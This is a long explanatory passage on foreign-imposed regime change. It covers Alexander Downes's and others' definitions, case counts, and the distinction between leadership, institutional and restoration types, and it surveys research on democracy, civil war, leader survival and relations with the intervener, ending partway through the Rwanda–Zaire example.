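# Variants of foreign-imposed regime change: overt, covert, leadership-only and institutional

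## What foreign-imposed regime change means

Foreign-imposed regime change occurs when the government of one state forcibly removes the ruler of another state, which remains at least formally independent. Vietnam did this in Cambodia when its army drove out Pol Pot in the winter of 1978–79, and the United States did it in Iraq in 2003. It can also happen without an invasion, as in 1953, when a domestic coup with American backing overthrew Iran's prime minister, Mohammad Mossadeq. Writers on the subject call the state that imposes the change the intervener and the state whose ruler falls the target, and they often shorten the phrase to "regime change".

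In *Catastrophic Success* (2021), the political scientist Alexander Downes defines foreign-imposed regime change strictly enough to list the cases since 1816. To qualify, the government of one state must remove the effective leader of another, by force or coercion, and the target must still be formally sovereign afterwards. Most disputes about what counts concern one of these two conditions.

### The parts of the definition

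The effective leader is the person who exercises power, whatever their formal title. In a presidential system this is normally the president. In Britain it is the prime minister, not the monarch, and in a one-party state it is often the head of the party. Forcing out a minister, a ceremonial president or someone with a legal claim to rule but no actual power does not count as regime change. Downes identifies effective leaders using Archigos, a dataset of political leaders, with a few changes. Goemans, Gleditsch and Chiozza, in *Introducing Archigos* (2009), mention Rafael Trujillo, who continued to rule the Dominican Republic between August 1938 and May 1942 without formally being president. If a foreign power had toppled the nominal president in 1940, it would not have changed the regime in Downes's sense.

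The removal must also be forcible or coerced. Rulers who resign under threat, before any fighting, count as coerced. Rulers who lose an election do not count, even if foreign pressure strongly influenced the vote. In the 1980s the United States backed the contras, rebels fighting the Nicaraguan government of Daniel Ortega. According to Peceny (2014), in *Article Review 26*, the contras helped push Ortega into the 1990 election. He lost, and an elected successor took over. Nicaragua in 1990 is therefore missing from the data that Downes and Jonathan Monten assembled for their 2013 article "Forced to Be Free?", which uses almost exactly the same definition.

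Foreign-imposed regime change requires a foreign government to remove the ruler, unlike an ordinary coup, in which a country's own officers or politicians do so without outside help. Many coups fall somewhere in between, and how directly the foreign government must be involved in the removal is probably the hardest question in the definition.

Finally, the target has to survive as a state, at least formally. The case still counts even though the new ruler may depend on the intervener for nearly everything. Downes compares regime change to installing new software, which leaves the machine much the same but puts its power to different uses. His example is Britain's demand during the First World War for an end to "Prussian militarism". Turning Germany into a democracy would not have changed its factories or its population, but the British hoped that it would make German strength less dangerous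 to them. Regime change appeals to an intervener because it hopes to get a friendly government without the expense of conquering the country, annexing it or keeping a permanent garrison there.

Downes admits that "regime" is the wrong word for what he studies. Political scientists ordinarily use it for the institutions through which a state governs itself, together with an ideology such as liberalism or communism. In that sense, the American regime includes Congress, the courts and the rules for choosing leaders, so a new president does not amount to a new regime. Downes's cases, however, require only a change of leader. He says "foreign-imposed leader removal" would be more accurate, but he keeps the familiar term because other scholars already use it for changes of leadership.

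Interveners differ in how much effort they put into changing institutions, and cases with no such effort still count as foreign-imposed regime change. The remaking of West Germany after 1945 is at one end of this range. Defining regime change by the removal of a leader makes cases easier to identify, because the leader can be named and the fall can usually be dated, while it is much harder to say when one set of institutions has become a different set. However, this definition excludes cases in which an intervener transforms a country's politics but leaves its ruler in place.

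### Removal without replacement

The definition does not require the intervener to choose the next ruler, though the intervener usually has someone friendlier in mind and installs that person. Vietnam, for example, invaded Cambodia intending to replace Pol Pot with Heng Samrin as head of the government, and it did so immediately.

When British troops invaded Afghanistan in 1839, they brought a replacement ruler with them. In 1878 they invaded again to depose the emir, Sher Ali, but brought no replacement. Sher Ali fled and put his son, Yakub Khan, on the throne. The British general Frederick Roberts then deposed Yakub Khan too, but could not find a suitable puppet. He left the throne empty for nine months, until the British agreed to let Abdur Rahman, the grandson of an earlier emir, take power.

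Downes counts all three removals. In Cambodia, the foreign power installed a replacement at once. Sher Ali chose his own successor from inside Afghanistan, and Yakub Khan's successor eventually took power with British consent. Because Downes counts leaders rather than wars, a single invasion can supply two cases.

Governments sometimes overthrow a ruler without settling who comes next. An intervener that frightens a leader into resigning, or kills one by assassination or from the air, has no troops in the capital to supervise the succession. Others act in haste. The Bush administration went to war in Afghanistan twenty-six days after the attacks of September 11, 2001, with no chosen successor to the Taliban leader, Mullah Omar. This counts against the view, which Downes attributes to some other scholars, that governments attempt regime change only when a suitable replacement is available.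 An intervener that wants to promote democracy may also not set out to empower anyone in particular, or its favourite may still have to win a vote.

An intervener's lack of a candidate at the start is weak evidence that it will refrain from choosing the new leader, though. Once Hamid Karzai had emerged during the Afghan war, the United States engineered his selection as interim leader, and elections in 2004 made his position official. In Iraq, some American officials had hoped to install the exile Ahmed Chalabi. When that proved impossible, the United States governed through its own administrator, Paul Bremer, for a year, then pressed a United Nations envoy to accept Ayad Allawi, who had close ties to the CIA, as interim prime minister. Two years later, the American ambassador decisively influenced the choice of Nouri al-Maliki. Downes argues that removing a leader and installing a new one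 are separate decisions. These cases also suggest that an intervener with an army in the country seldom leaves the choice of a new leader to others for long.

The same gap appears in Archigos, where Goemans and colleagues list 72 leaders whom another state deposed between 1875 and 2004 and only 41 whom another state imposed. Part of the difference arises because they do not count foreign support for a candidate as imposition, but that probably does not explain all of it.

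### Three routes, and the concept's neighbours

An intervener can bring a leader down in three ways. It can threaten to attack unless the leader goes. Strategists call this a compellent threat because it demands an action instead of forbidding one. In Haiti in 1994, for example, the military ruler, Raoul Cédras, agreed to leave when an American invasion force was already on its way. The intervener can also invade, as Vietnam did in Cambodia, or work with a faction inside the target country or in a nearby state, openly or in secret.

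Cases of this last kind vary widely. In International Security's policy brief *Why Foreign-Imposed Regime Change Is Rarely a Path to Democracy* (2012), Downes and Monten describe how a coalition of NATO countries openly intervened on the side of Libyan insurgents in 2011 and Muammar Gaddafi's government fell. They also treat the American-backed coups in Iran in 1953 and Chile in 1973 as imposed regime change, although an American army did not take the capital in either country.

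Goemans and colleagues would classify those coups differently. They record a foreign-imposed exit only when another state removes the leader directly, as in a successful invasion. They code a coup by domestic forces as an irregular exit, meaning a loss of office that breaks the country's own rules, even when a foreign government is known to have orchestrated it. Their examples are Mossadeq in Iran and Salvador Allende in Chile.

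Both rules are defensible. Under the Archigos rule, coders don't have to judge how much a secret operation contributed to a coup that local officers might have attempted anyway. Under Downes's approach they do, often from poor records, but the data would otherwise miss much of what intelligence services do. The choice of rule determines whether an operation without foreign soldiers counts as a case.

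Regime change is easier to distinguish from annexation and state death. In an annexation, the intervener takes some or all of the target's territory for itself. A state that loses only a province stays independent, and its ruler may well stay in office. Scholars use the term "state death" when a whole state disappears, through annexation or in some other way, whereas a state that undergoes regime change continues to exist.

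Military occupation means that a foreign army controls territory for a time. It can follow a regime change, as it did in Iraq, or happen without one, as when an army holds a border province but leaves the national government in place. The term "formally sovereign" is broad enough to include Iraq, even though a foreign official ran the country for a year.

Downes also distinguishes foreign-imposed regime change from imposed polities, the literature's term for governments that outsiders establish in new states emerging from colonial rule. A departing empire may thoroughly shape such a government, but it does not remove a sovereign state's leader, because no sovereign state existed beforehand.

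### How many cases there are

Published totals run from 72 to 209, and most of the spread comes from what the researchers decided to count.

| Study | What makes a case | Period | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Downes | A foreign government removes the effective leader | 1816–2008 | 120 |
| Downes and Monten, 2013 article | Almost the same wording | From 1816; last case Iraq, 2003 | 107 |
| Goemans and colleagues | Another state removes the leader directly | 1875–2004 | 72 |
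| John Owen | A state uses force to promote a form of government abroad | 1510–2010 | 209 |

The political scientist John Owen's total is the largest, but it covers five centuries and averages about four cases a decade, compared with roughly six for Downes and between five and six for Archigos. Owen also counts a different kind of case, the use of force to promote a form of government. A state can do this without toppling a leader, or topple a leader without caring about the form of government, so his list and the other two each include cases that the other leaves out.

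The thirteen-case difference between the 2013 article and the book is harder to attribute to definitions, because the definition barely changed. It must come from the later end date or from new judgments about particular episodes, since two people can apply the same definition to nineteenth-century Central America and disagree about which episodes count.

The Archigos total also depends on which removals count as foreign. Goemans and colleagues separately mark 21 leaders who lost office after 1918 to domestic opponents with foreign support: eleven to rebels, four to the military, three to popular protest and three to other members of the government. Counting them as foreign removals would make the list noticeably longer.

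The published versions of these counts all end before the fall of Gaddafi in 2011. The University of Rochester's *Archigos* page has a later version of the leader data that runs to the end of 2015.

Downes's book counts 153 interveners in its 120 removals, according to Swanson's *Overthrowing Governments Is a Giant Failure* (2022), so some governments must have acted together. The United States took part in 33 removals, and Britain and the Soviet Union in 16 each. Smaller states also intervened. Guatemala took part in eight removals and was the target of four. Honduras had eight leaders removed this way, more than any other country.

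Swanson, who writes for the campaign group World BEYOND War, calls the list "super-selective" and complains that it omits failed attempts. Peceny raises the same objection more carefully about the 2013 data. The contras never overthrew Ortega, and UNITA, a rebel movement with American support, lost its war in Angola, so the data include neither effort. They also omit interventions to settle civil wars, such as the one that led to the Dayton Accords in Bosnia. Peceny would include cases in which the United States pushed an allied government to liberalise without deposing its leader, as he thinks it did in the Philippines during the Huk rebellion of the early Cold War and in El Salvador in the 1980s.

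He expects that adding the settlements and the allies would make foreign intervention look better for democracy, and that adding the failures would make it look worse. He guesses that the result would be "a wash", though he says nobody can be sure. Omitting the failures does little harm to a study of what happens to countries after their rulers fall. But it is a serious gap for a government deciding whether to try to remove a ruler, because it can't work out the odds of success from successful removals alone.

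Even the cases that meet every condition vary. In some, the intervener replaced one person and left, while in others it stayed to write a constitution and organise elections. Some interveners announced what they were doing, while others did not publicly acknowledge any part in it, in operations that the political scientist Lindsey O'Rourke classes as covert. Researchers have therefore sorted regime changes by how much the intervener changed besides the leader and how openly it acted.

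## Replacing a leader, rebuilding institutions, restoring an old government

*Forced to Be Free?* (2013), by Alexander Downes and Jonathan Monten, sorts regime changes by what the intervener did besides removing the ruler. Downes and Monten wanted to know whether military intervention spreads democracy. Optimists pointed to West Germany and Japan, while pessimists thought those two countries were exceptions and that Iraq and Afghanistan were more typical. A third group agreed that intervention usually does little for democracy, but held that a democratic intervener can succeed if it sets out to build democracy and spends heavily on it. To test this last claim, Downes and Monten separated interveners that tried to build democracy from those that didn't.

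In some of the cases Downes and Monten studied, the intervener only replaced the leader. In others, according to Peceny's review, it also made significant efforts to promote democratic institutions. Peceny calls forcible removal followed by vigorous democracy-building relatively rare. Still, Downes and Monten found that several democracies had tried to build democratic institutions in the countries they invaded, often enough to count against an earlier argument by Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and George Downs that democracies would rather install a friendly dictator than risk what a foreign electorate might choose.

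*Catastrophic Success*, Downes's book of 2021, has three types, which James Lee Ray, a political scientist at Vanderbilt University, sets out in a short notice of the book. Their rules are roughly these:

- In a leadership regime change, the intervener removes the leader and does little or nothing to rebuild institutions.
- In an institutional regime change, the intervener removes the leader and also takes concrete steps to build new governing institutions.
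- In a restoration, the intervener returns to power a government that someone else had recently overthrown.

The book also examines different outcomes from the article, namely civil war, the survival of foreign-installed leaders, and later conflict between intervener and target. For these outcomes, whether new institutions support the new ruler matters more than whether they are democratic. A ruling party with a secret police can support a ruler as well as an elected parliament can, at least for a while. In the chapter *Foreign-Imposed Regime Change and the Survival of Leaders* (2021), Downes describes leadership changes as swapping one leader for another with little attention to "supporting institutions".

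Leadership regime change is the most common of the three types, according to a review of the book in Responsible Statecraft (2021), an online foreign-policy magazine. If each of the book's 120 removals belongs to exactly one type, then more than a third of them, or over 40, must be leadership changes, and the real number may be much higher.

### What counts as a concrete step

The usual example of an institutional step is sponsoring elections, which Downes and Monten cite in both the article and the International Security brief. Drafting a constitution, licensing political parties and setting up courts are plausibly steps of the same kind, since they also change how a country chooses and restrains its rulers. Speeches don't count, so if an American president promises democracy and then installs a general, the United States has only replaced a leader.

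The intervener also has to take the step itself. In October 1954 Carlos Castillo Armas, whom the United States had just helped into power in Guatemala, had himself confirmed as president in a plebiscite with no opponent. He was strengthening his own claim to power, so the plebiscite is no reason to move Guatemala out of the leadership group.

The book's rule does not require the new institutions to be democratic. After Vietnam drove out Pol Pot, it put Heng Samrin in office, and Vietnamese advisers helped to build a one-party communist state, with ministries, provincial offices and an army, in a country where the Khmer Rouge had abolished money and closed the schools. Cambodia in 1979 therefore fits the book's institutional type. It is hard to place in the 2013 scheme, because the institutions Vietnam built were not democratic. "Institutional" may cover different cases in the two works, so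 counts from one should not be compared with counts from the other without checking this.

Monarchies have also imposed their preferred institutions. According to Peceny, the earliest case in the 2013 data dates from 1821, when Austria drove revolutionaries from power in the Kingdom of the Two Sicilies. The revolutionaries had forced King Ferdinand to accept a constitution the previous year. After the Austrian army defeated them, Ferdinand abolished the constitution and ruled as an absolute monarch again. Absolute rule had ended less than a year earlier, so this looks more like a restoration than the creation of new institutions, but Austria still intervened on behalf of a non-democratic system.

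### The clear cases

Iran in 1953, Guatemala in 1954 and Chile in 1973 are the standard examples of leadership regime change. In each country, the United States gave local forces largely covert help to bring down the government, and a dictator took over. The United States did not then organise competitive elections or send officials to redesign the state.

Chile fits the leadership group less well than the other two cases. The International Security brief describes leadership changes as interventions that leave the target's wider institutions intact, but after the coup in Chile, the junta under Augusto Pinochet closed Congress, suppressed the political parties and, in 1980, introduced its own constitution. Chile belongs in the group only because Chileans, rather than the United States, made these changes. "Intact" therefore has to mean that the intervener left the institutions alone, even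 if the new ruler later changed them.

The coup in Iran was much closer to a change of leader than to a restoration. It moved power from the prime minister, Mossadeq, who was the effective leader, to the shah, Mohammad Reza Pahlavi, under a constitution that formally stayed in force. The shah's return could look like a restoration because he had been on the throne since 1941 and had fled abroad a few days before the coup succeeded, but Mossadeq had not come to power by overthrowing a government of the shah's.

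The American-led occupations of Japan and West Germany, which brought a wide range of liberalising reforms from 1945 onwards, both count as institutional regime change. In Japan, American officials drafted a constitution in early 1946 and pressed the Japanese government to adopt it. In western Germany, the American, British and French authorities licensed parties and allowed local elections, and in 1948 they told the heads of the German states to convene an assembly to draft a constitution. Germans wrote the text and the occupiers approved it. Japan kept its emperor and most of its civil service, so regime change can count as institutional even when some existing institutions survive.

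After fighting their way into France, Belgium and the Netherlands, the Allies restored long-standing democratic governments that the war had interrupted. These cases therefore provide little evidence about whether outsiders can create democracy where it did not exist before. Without a separate type for restorations, a coder might count them with West Germany and Japan as successes for democracy-building, which Downes and Monten think would be a mistake.

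Restoration did not always bring back the old government unchanged. The Belgian and Dutch governments spent the occupation in London and came home as the Germans withdrew. In France, the last prime minister of the Third Republic did not return to office. Charles de Gaulle headed a provisional government, and French voters approved a new constitution in 1946. France is a restoration only in the sense that democratic government came back.

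Haiti in 1994 is a clearer example. After Raoul Cédras agreed to step down, Jean-Bertrand Aristide returned to the presidency, which he had won in an election and lost in a 1991 army coup.

The restoration rule also depends on how recently the old government fell. Zahir Shah, the Afghan king, lost his throne in a 1973 coup, and two further coups, a Soviet invasion and a civil war then destroyed the state he had ruled. If the United States had put him back in power in 2001, he would have needed new institutions almost as much as Karzai did. Restoration seems to deserve its own type because the old institutions, and people loyal to them, still exist and can be used again. Some of the statistical comparisons in Downes's book set leadership changes against institutional changes and restorations combined. That grouping makes sense if what matters is whether the new ruler has institutions to rely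 on, wherever they came from.

### Afghanistan and Iraq: intention, effort or result

Afghanistan after 2001 and Iraq after 2003 seem to fit both the leader-replacement and institution-building types. American officials largely chose the first leaders of both countries, Karzai and Allawi. Both countries also acquired new constitutions and held national elections under American sponsorship.

Leadership-only and institutional regime change overlap less than they seem to. A case can be institutional whether or not the intervener chose the leader, because the type depends on what else the intervener did. Downes points out that promoting democracy and getting a particular leader into power are compatible aims. An intervener that handpicks a prime minister and then sponsors elections has therefore carried out an institutional regime change, even if it hopes its favourite will win.

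This answer holds if coders judge the intervener's effort. The two wars would be much harder to classify if coders instead judged the intervener's intentions or results.

Coding cases by intention requires deciding whose intention counts, and at what date. American leaders justified the invasions of Afghanistan and Iraq partly by saying that new democracies would start a wave of democratisation in the region. But the Bush administration attacked Afghanistan with no successor to Mullah Omar in mind, so it is unlikely to have had a detailed plan for Afghan institutions. Officials disagreed about Iraq, and those who hoped to install Ahmed Chalabi intended something closer to a leadership change. Public statements don't settle what was intended, since almost any invader has reason to describe its aims as generous.

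Coding by result is worse because the classification depends on what counts as a result and when the coder is working. Ten years after the invasion, Downes and Monten noted that Iraq was barely more democratic than before on the ratings of Freedom House, which scores countries' political rights and civil liberties. Iraq would not count as an institutional change if the change had to produce a working democracy, but it would if new institutions were enough, since its 2005 constitution outlasted the occupation. Afghanistan's 2004 constitution lasted until the Taliban returned to power in 2021, so coders working in 2010 and 2022 might classify the same invasion differently.

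A more serious problem with coding cases by their results is that if only successful rebuilding counts as institutional change, institutional changes succeed by definition, and the types can't help explain whether they work. Downes and Monten's main conclusion in 2013 was that sponsoring elections and similar reforms is not enough unless conditions in the target already favour democracy. They could not have reached it from data that classified the failed attempts as something else.

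| Case | Judged by intention | Judged by effort | Judged by result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chile, 1973 | Leadership | Leadership | Institutional, since a dictatorship with its own constitution replaced a democracy |
| Japan, 1945 | Institutional | Institutional | Institutional |
| Afghanistan, 2001 | Unclear at the outset, institutional later | Institutional | Institutional until 2021, doubtful afterwards |
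| Iraq, 2003 | Disputed, because officials wanted different things | Institutional | Institutional if new institutions suffice, doubtful if they must be democratic |

The published wording ("concrete steps" in the brief and "significant efforts" in Peceny's review) suggests effort, which is probably the best of the three choices because coders can check it against events and it leaves open whether the rebuilding worked.

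This way of classifying cases has weaknesses, though. Downes calls the degree to which interveners promote institutions "a variable", so any two-category scheme has to draw a line somewhere along that scale. A single hastily arranged election and the nearly seven-year occupation of Japan would both count as concrete steps. Coders also have to decide how long after a leader's removal to look for such steps. Afghanistan, for example, did not hold its presidential election until three years after the invasion.

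How much an intervener tries to rebuild may also depend on how the removal went. If the new ruler establishes control quickly, the intervener may see no need to rebuild institutions. If the old army dissolves and an insurgency begins, the intervener may build far more than it planned, or give up and leave. If so, events in the target country partly determine the type of regime change, and any comparison of outcomes between types has to account for that.

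The wars in Afghanistan and Iraq matter less to the 2013 findings than their prominence suggests, because the article's statistical test covers only twentieth-century regime changes, seventy in all. Both wars fall within the period of the book's 120 cases.

### Starting from institutions instead

Unlike Downes, John Owen uses "regime" in its ordinary sense of institutions and ideology. In *The Foreign Imposition of Domestic Institutions* (2002), he identified 198 cases between 1555 and 2000 in which states used force to promote domestic institutions abroad. His *Clash of Ideas in World Politics* extended the period and defined the practice as one state's use of force to alter or preserve another's domestic regime.

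Democracies are not the only states that promote their own systems. In *The Ideas-Power Nexus*, Owen lists monarchies, communist and fascist states, and in earlier centuries Catholic and Protestant ones, all of which used means up to and including lethal force to spread or protect their systems. His cases cluster in three periods, which Haas (2012), in *Review Essay on John M. Owen*, dates to 1520–1650, 1770–1850 and 1917 onwards. These roughly match the religious wars, the age of revolutions, and the conflicts between communism, fascism and liberal democracy, together with what has followed them.

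Owen's explanation also makes it harder to separate wanting a friendly leader from wanting new institutions. He argues that a great power in need of influence will impose whatever institutions are most likely to keep people who share its ideology in power. A communist state, for example, exports one-party rule because that system keeps communists in office. If he is right, changing institutions is often a more thorough way to achieve what a leadership change is meant to achieve, and an intervener's choice between them may reflect how secure it thinks its favoured leader will be more than it reflects its ideals.

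Owen's rule excludes interventions in which the intervener cared who ruled but not how. When the British replaced one Afghan emir with another in the nineteenth century, Afghanistan remained a monarchy. Downes counts those removals, but Owen's rule appears to exclude them. Coups like those in Iran and Chile may or may not meet Owen's definition either, because local soldiers did most of the fighting and a coder has to decide whether backing them amounts to a use of force by the United States.

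Downes's rule leaves out any intervention in which no leader fell, including failed attempts. Owen's wording covers these, since a state can use force to alter a regime without succeeding. Downes's rule also excludes foreign help that keeps an existing government in power. Peceny mentions French interventions in sub-Saharan Africa and British ones in the Middle East on behalf of autocratic allies, and he thinks Downes and Monten were right to omit them because the intervener was not trying to change anything. Owen groups force that preserves a regime with force that alters one, because both can keep a rival ideology out of a neighbouring country and protect the intervener's influence there.

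The Two Sicilies in 1821 meets both definitions. It meets Owen's because Austria used force to end constitutional government, and Downes's because the revolutionaries held effective power, even though the king kept his crown. If Ferdinand had been the effective ruler under the constitution and Austria had merely forced him to abolish it, institutions would still have changed by force, but no leader would have fallen, so Downes would not have counted the case. Reshaping another state's institutions through money or advice alone, without removing a leader, meets neither definition.

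## How outcomes differ between leadership and institutional change

Leadership changes seem to turn out worse for the target country than institutional changes. The size of the gap depends on the outcome, and part of it may arise because interveners attempt the two types in different places. Researchers have mostly studied whether the target becomes a democracy, whether it has a civil war, how its new ruler loses power, and how well it gets along with the intervener afterwards.

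### Democracy

Downes and Monten would have learned little about the effect of regime change by counting how many of the seventy cases in "Forced to Be Free?" led to democracy, because governments don't choose their targets at random, a problem statisticians call a selection effect. Weak and poor countries are the easiest to overthrow, and they seldom become stable democracies even when outsiders leave them alone. If most of them are still dictatorships ten years after an invasion, the invasion may have had little to do with it.

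Downes and Monten used matching. This method pairs each country that underwent a regime change with one that did not but was similar beforehand in ways that affect democracy, such as wealth, and then compares their outcomes. Suppose that five of fifty targets became democracies. Intervention would seem to have helped if only one of the fifty similar countries did so, but to have made no difference if five did.

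According to the International Security brief, targets of foreign-imposed regime change gained little democracy on average compared with similar countries, and they were no more likely to become consolidated (firmly established) democracies. Democratic interveners did no better than authoritarian ones, and the United States did no better than other democracies.

Leadership changes were the least likely of the types to bring lasting democratic progress. Downes and Monten think this is partly because a ruler installed by foreigners often has few supporters at home and therefore good reason to avoid a free election. Such a ruler may also depend on the foreign government for support, or care more about securing power than about reform.

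Institutional changes did better, but only in some countries. They were more likely to succeed where the economy was developed, where the population had no deep ethnic or social divisions, and where people had lived under a democratic government before. West Germany and Japan had industrial economies and little ethnic or linguistic diversity when the occupations began. Germany had also been a democracy under the Weimar Republic, and party politicians had led several Japanese governments in the 1920s. In Iraq, the invasion set off a violent conflict between Sunnis and Shias, which made it much harder for politicians to agree on sharing power.

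Downes and Monten see a paradox in spreading democracy by force, because the countries whose governments are easiest to overthrow, such as Afghanistan and Libya, are also the ones where new democratic institutions are least likely to last.

How much institution-building helps on its own is less certain. Peceny compares several of the article's estimates. In the simplest, which includes only institutional efforts and democracy, the relationship between the two is positive and statistically significant. It is also strong when all 6,618 observations are used in a rare-events logit (a form of regression for outcomes that seldom happen, such as a transition to democracy). But with the matched data, the relationship is significant only at the 0.10 level.

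If institution-building had no effect, chance would produce a result at least this strong up to one time in ten. Political scientists usually require this probability to be no more than one in twenty. Peceny agrees with Downes and Monten that the matched estimates deserve more weight, because the larger model includes thousands of observations that may not be comparable. But matching discards much of the data, and a smaller sample makes a real effect harder to detect. The weaker result could mean that institution-building looked more effective than it was because interveners mostly tried it in countries with good prospects for democracy, or that there are too few cases to tell.

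Peceny objects that the data omit peace settlements, pressure on allies and failed attempts, an objection that matters most for this borderline estimate. He asks whether matching would still give an inconclusive answer if the data included the Central American and Balkan countries of the 1990s, and he suspects that the case for active democracy-building might then look stronger.

He may be right, but a peace settlement usually has the consent of at least some of the warring parties, and an ally under pressure keeps its ruler. Good results in those countries would be evidence that foreign involvement can help democracy, which is a broader claim than the one Downes and Monten tested.

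William Nomikos stayed closer to the original data when he challenged the article in *Correspondence* (2013), by Nomikos, Downes and Monten. He reclassified some of the cases as "foreign-imposed democratization" and estimated the effect of that category. Vigorous democracy-building is rare, so reclassifying a few cases can change the conclusion when the estimate is already near the usual threshold for statistical significance. The reasons for reclassifying them matter because cases chosen for their democratic results would succeed by definition.

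Researchers also disagree about why West Germany and Japan succeeded. A 2020 literature review from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank sceptical of regime change, notes that only three of the 28 American cases in Downes and Monten's data produced a lasting democracy. Like Downes and Monten, it attributes the post-war successes to favourable conditions. James Dobbins and his colleagues at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, instead emphasise how much time, manpower and money the intervener commits. David Edelstein, a political scientist at Georgetown University, points to the Soviet threat, which made Germans and Japanese more willing to accept an occupier's protection and gave the United States a reason to stay.

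West Germany and Japan can't settle this argument, because they had favourable conditions, a large American commitment and a common enemy all at once. Iraq is more informative, because the democratic gains there were small despite enormous spending. The International Security brief puts the cost of the war at over $4.5 trillion, including interest and veterans' care. Great effort is evidently not enough to build democracy, although it may be necessary.

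### Civil war and the scattered army

Civil war often follows regime change. In his 2011 essay *Regime Change Doesn't Work*, Downes reported that more than 40 per cent of targets had a civil war within ten years. In his 2021 book, he put the share at about one-third. These figures don't show how many of the wars would have happened anyway, but Downes concludes in the book that regime change makes civil war more likely. According to the Cato Institute review, this is the most consistent finding in the research.

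Some of the violence comes from the new government's efforts to destroy what remains of the old one. After a Romanian invasion brought down Béla Kun's communist government in Hungary in 1919, Miklós Horthy's forces killed roughly 5,000 suspected communists and sympathisers in the "White Terror". Similar purges followed the coups in Guatemala and Chile.

Another cause is the collapse of the defeated army, one of the two main mechanisms in Downes's book. An invader may beat an army quickly without capturing most of it. The soldiers go home or into the countryside, many with their weapons, and still know their old officers and comrades. They have lost their pay and standing, and may expect little from the new rulers. If they can find somewhere safe to regroup, they can begin an insurgency before the new government has an army able to stop them. Downes and O'Rourke, in *The Regime Change Temptation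 in Venezuela* (2025), warn that even a decisive victory on land can lead to an insurgency in this way.

In Cambodia, the Vietnamese army easily defeated the Khmer Rouge in conventional battles in the winter of 1978–79, but Pol Pot, other leaders and many fighters escaped to the jungle along the Thai and Laotian borders. They fought Heng Samrin's government and the Vietnamese occupiers for the next decade. In Iraq, much of the army had already gone home when Paul Bremer formally dissolved it in May 2003, leaving several hundred thousand trained men without jobs. Some Sunni ex-soldiers then took up arms against the Americans and the new order. In Japan, by contrast, the emperor announced the surrender in August 1945, and the armed forces largely obeyed and gave up their weapons.

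Building institutions does not prevent an army from scattering. Cambodia and Iraq both count as institutional changes if coders go by the intervener's effort, and both had long insurgencies. An army may even be more likely to scatter in an institutional change, because the intervener usually has to invade and occupy a country to rebuild its institutions. A leadership change by coup can avoid this problem when the country's own army carries it out, as in Chile, because the army remains intact and in control.

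Civil war can also begin later, when the new rulers reverse popular policies or adopt unpopular ones. In Guatemala, the 1954 coup overthrew President Jacobo Árbenz, whose land reform had transferred land from large owners such as the United Fruit Company to peasants. His successors undid the reform. Miguel Ydígoras Fuentes, who became president in 1958, then angered many army officers by letting the CIA train Cuban exiles in the country for the Bay of Pigs invasion. A group of officers rebelled in November 1960, and the civil war that grew out of their rebellion lasted more than thirty years and killed about 200,000 people.

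An earlier American intervention in the Dominican Republic had a similar result. The United States ousted the interim president, Francisco Henríquez y Carvajal, in 1916, and an insurgency continued until 1922. One of its main causes was a redistribution of land that favoured American sugar companies and took property from many Dominicans.

Downes argues that the amount of institution-building affects the risk of conflict inside the target state. Institutions seem most likely to help with resentment that builds slowly, because a ruler with a functioning party, police force or parliament has more ways to buy off opponents, hear their complaints or suppress them. Institutions offer less protection in the first months after an invasion, when the old army is scattering and the new institutions barely exist.

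### The problem of two masters

Downes's other main mechanism is the conflict that often arises between what the intervener wants from the new ruler and what people at home want. An intervener overthrows a government to get different policies, and it expects the successor to deliver them. But the successor also needs support, or at least acceptance, at home. If the ruler does what the intervener wants, domestic opponents gain followers and may attempt a coup or a revolt, but siding with the public may lead the intervener to cut off its support or turn hostile.

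This dilemma gets worse the more the patron's demands differ from the public's. A ruler can satisfy both when they want nearly the same thing. West German leaders after 1949, for example, could cooperate closely with the United States because many of their voters also feared the Soviet Union. When the demands are far apart, any compromise is likely to anger one side and may anger both.

Ydígoras gave the United States what it wanted and lost the loyalty of part of his army. Hamid Karzai instead came to disagree with the United States so often that he eventually sent its government a message of "extreme anger".

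In their 2025 article, Downes and O'Rourke say that foreign-installed rulers are more likely than other leaders to be removed by force, and that this happens to nearly half of them. That figure includes both open and secret operations. In his chapter on leader survival, Downes argues that the danger is greatest after leadership changes, which make irregular removal more likely and regular removal, such as losing an election, less likely.

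These two effects probably have the same cause. A ruler with little support at home avoids elections that might end in defeat, and opponents who can't vote the ruler out are left with force. In Guatemala, a palace guard shot Carlos Castillo Armas dead in 1957, less than three years after his uncontested plebiscite. The shah of Iran ruled for a quarter of a century after the 1953 coup before a revolution drove him out. Augusto Pinochet is a partial exception. He lost a 1988 plebiscite held under his own constitution and handed over power in 1990. By then his regime had institutions of its own to rely on.

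New institutions should reduce the risk of violent removal, because they give a ruler something besides the patron to rely on and may give opponents a peaceful way to compete. But they don't remove the conflict between the patron and the public. Elections can worsen it, since a leader who answers to voters has more reason to refuse unpopular foreign demands. An intervener may therefore have to choose between a secure ruler and an obedient one. Bueno de Mesquita and Downs gave this accountability to voters as a reason for interveners to prefer dictators.

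The political scientist James Fearon, in a reply to Downes in Boston Review, doubted that how long a leader rules and how that rule ends are good measures of whether the United States gained from installing the leader. This objection is serious if the question is whether regime change served the intervener. The shah's fall counts as an irregular removal, but American officials had a close ally in Tehran for 25 years, and some of them might have thought the coup worthwhile. The objection is weaker if the question is what happened to the target country, because a violent end to a government is usually bad for the country. Fearon also observed that American leaders pursue regime change even though they know it can be destabilising and expensive.

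### Relations with the intervener

In *You Can't Always Get What You Want*, Downes and O'Rourke (2016) used a new dataset and a study of the Congo wars to test whether new governments are friendlier to the intervener. They concluded that regime change damages relations more often than it improves them. Their statistical analysis measured militarised disputes, in which one state threatens, displays or uses military force against another. They found that most regime changes either did not make such disputes less likely or made them more likely.

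That finding combines two results with different implications. If disputes become more likely, the policy has backfired and left the intervener worse off. If their likelihood stays the same, the intervener has gained little from the regime change, at least on this measure. Both results contradict the usual reason for intervening.

Downes and O'Rourke describe the difficulty as a principal-agent problem, in which someone must rely on another person whose interests differ from their own. The two-masters dilemma can lead to conflict between the states in two ways. The imposed leader may give in to domestic pressure and defy the patron, or opponents may overthrow the leader and bring in a government hostile to the patron.

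Their main example is Rwanda's replacement of Zaire's ruler, Mobutu Sese Seko, with Laurent-Désiré Kabila. After the Rwandan genocide of 1994, many of the Hutu soldiers and militiamen responsible for it fled to eastern Zaire and raided Rwanda from there. Mobutu did not stop them. Rwanda backed a rebellion under Kabila, who took the capital in May 1997 and renamed the country the Democratic Republic of the Congo.

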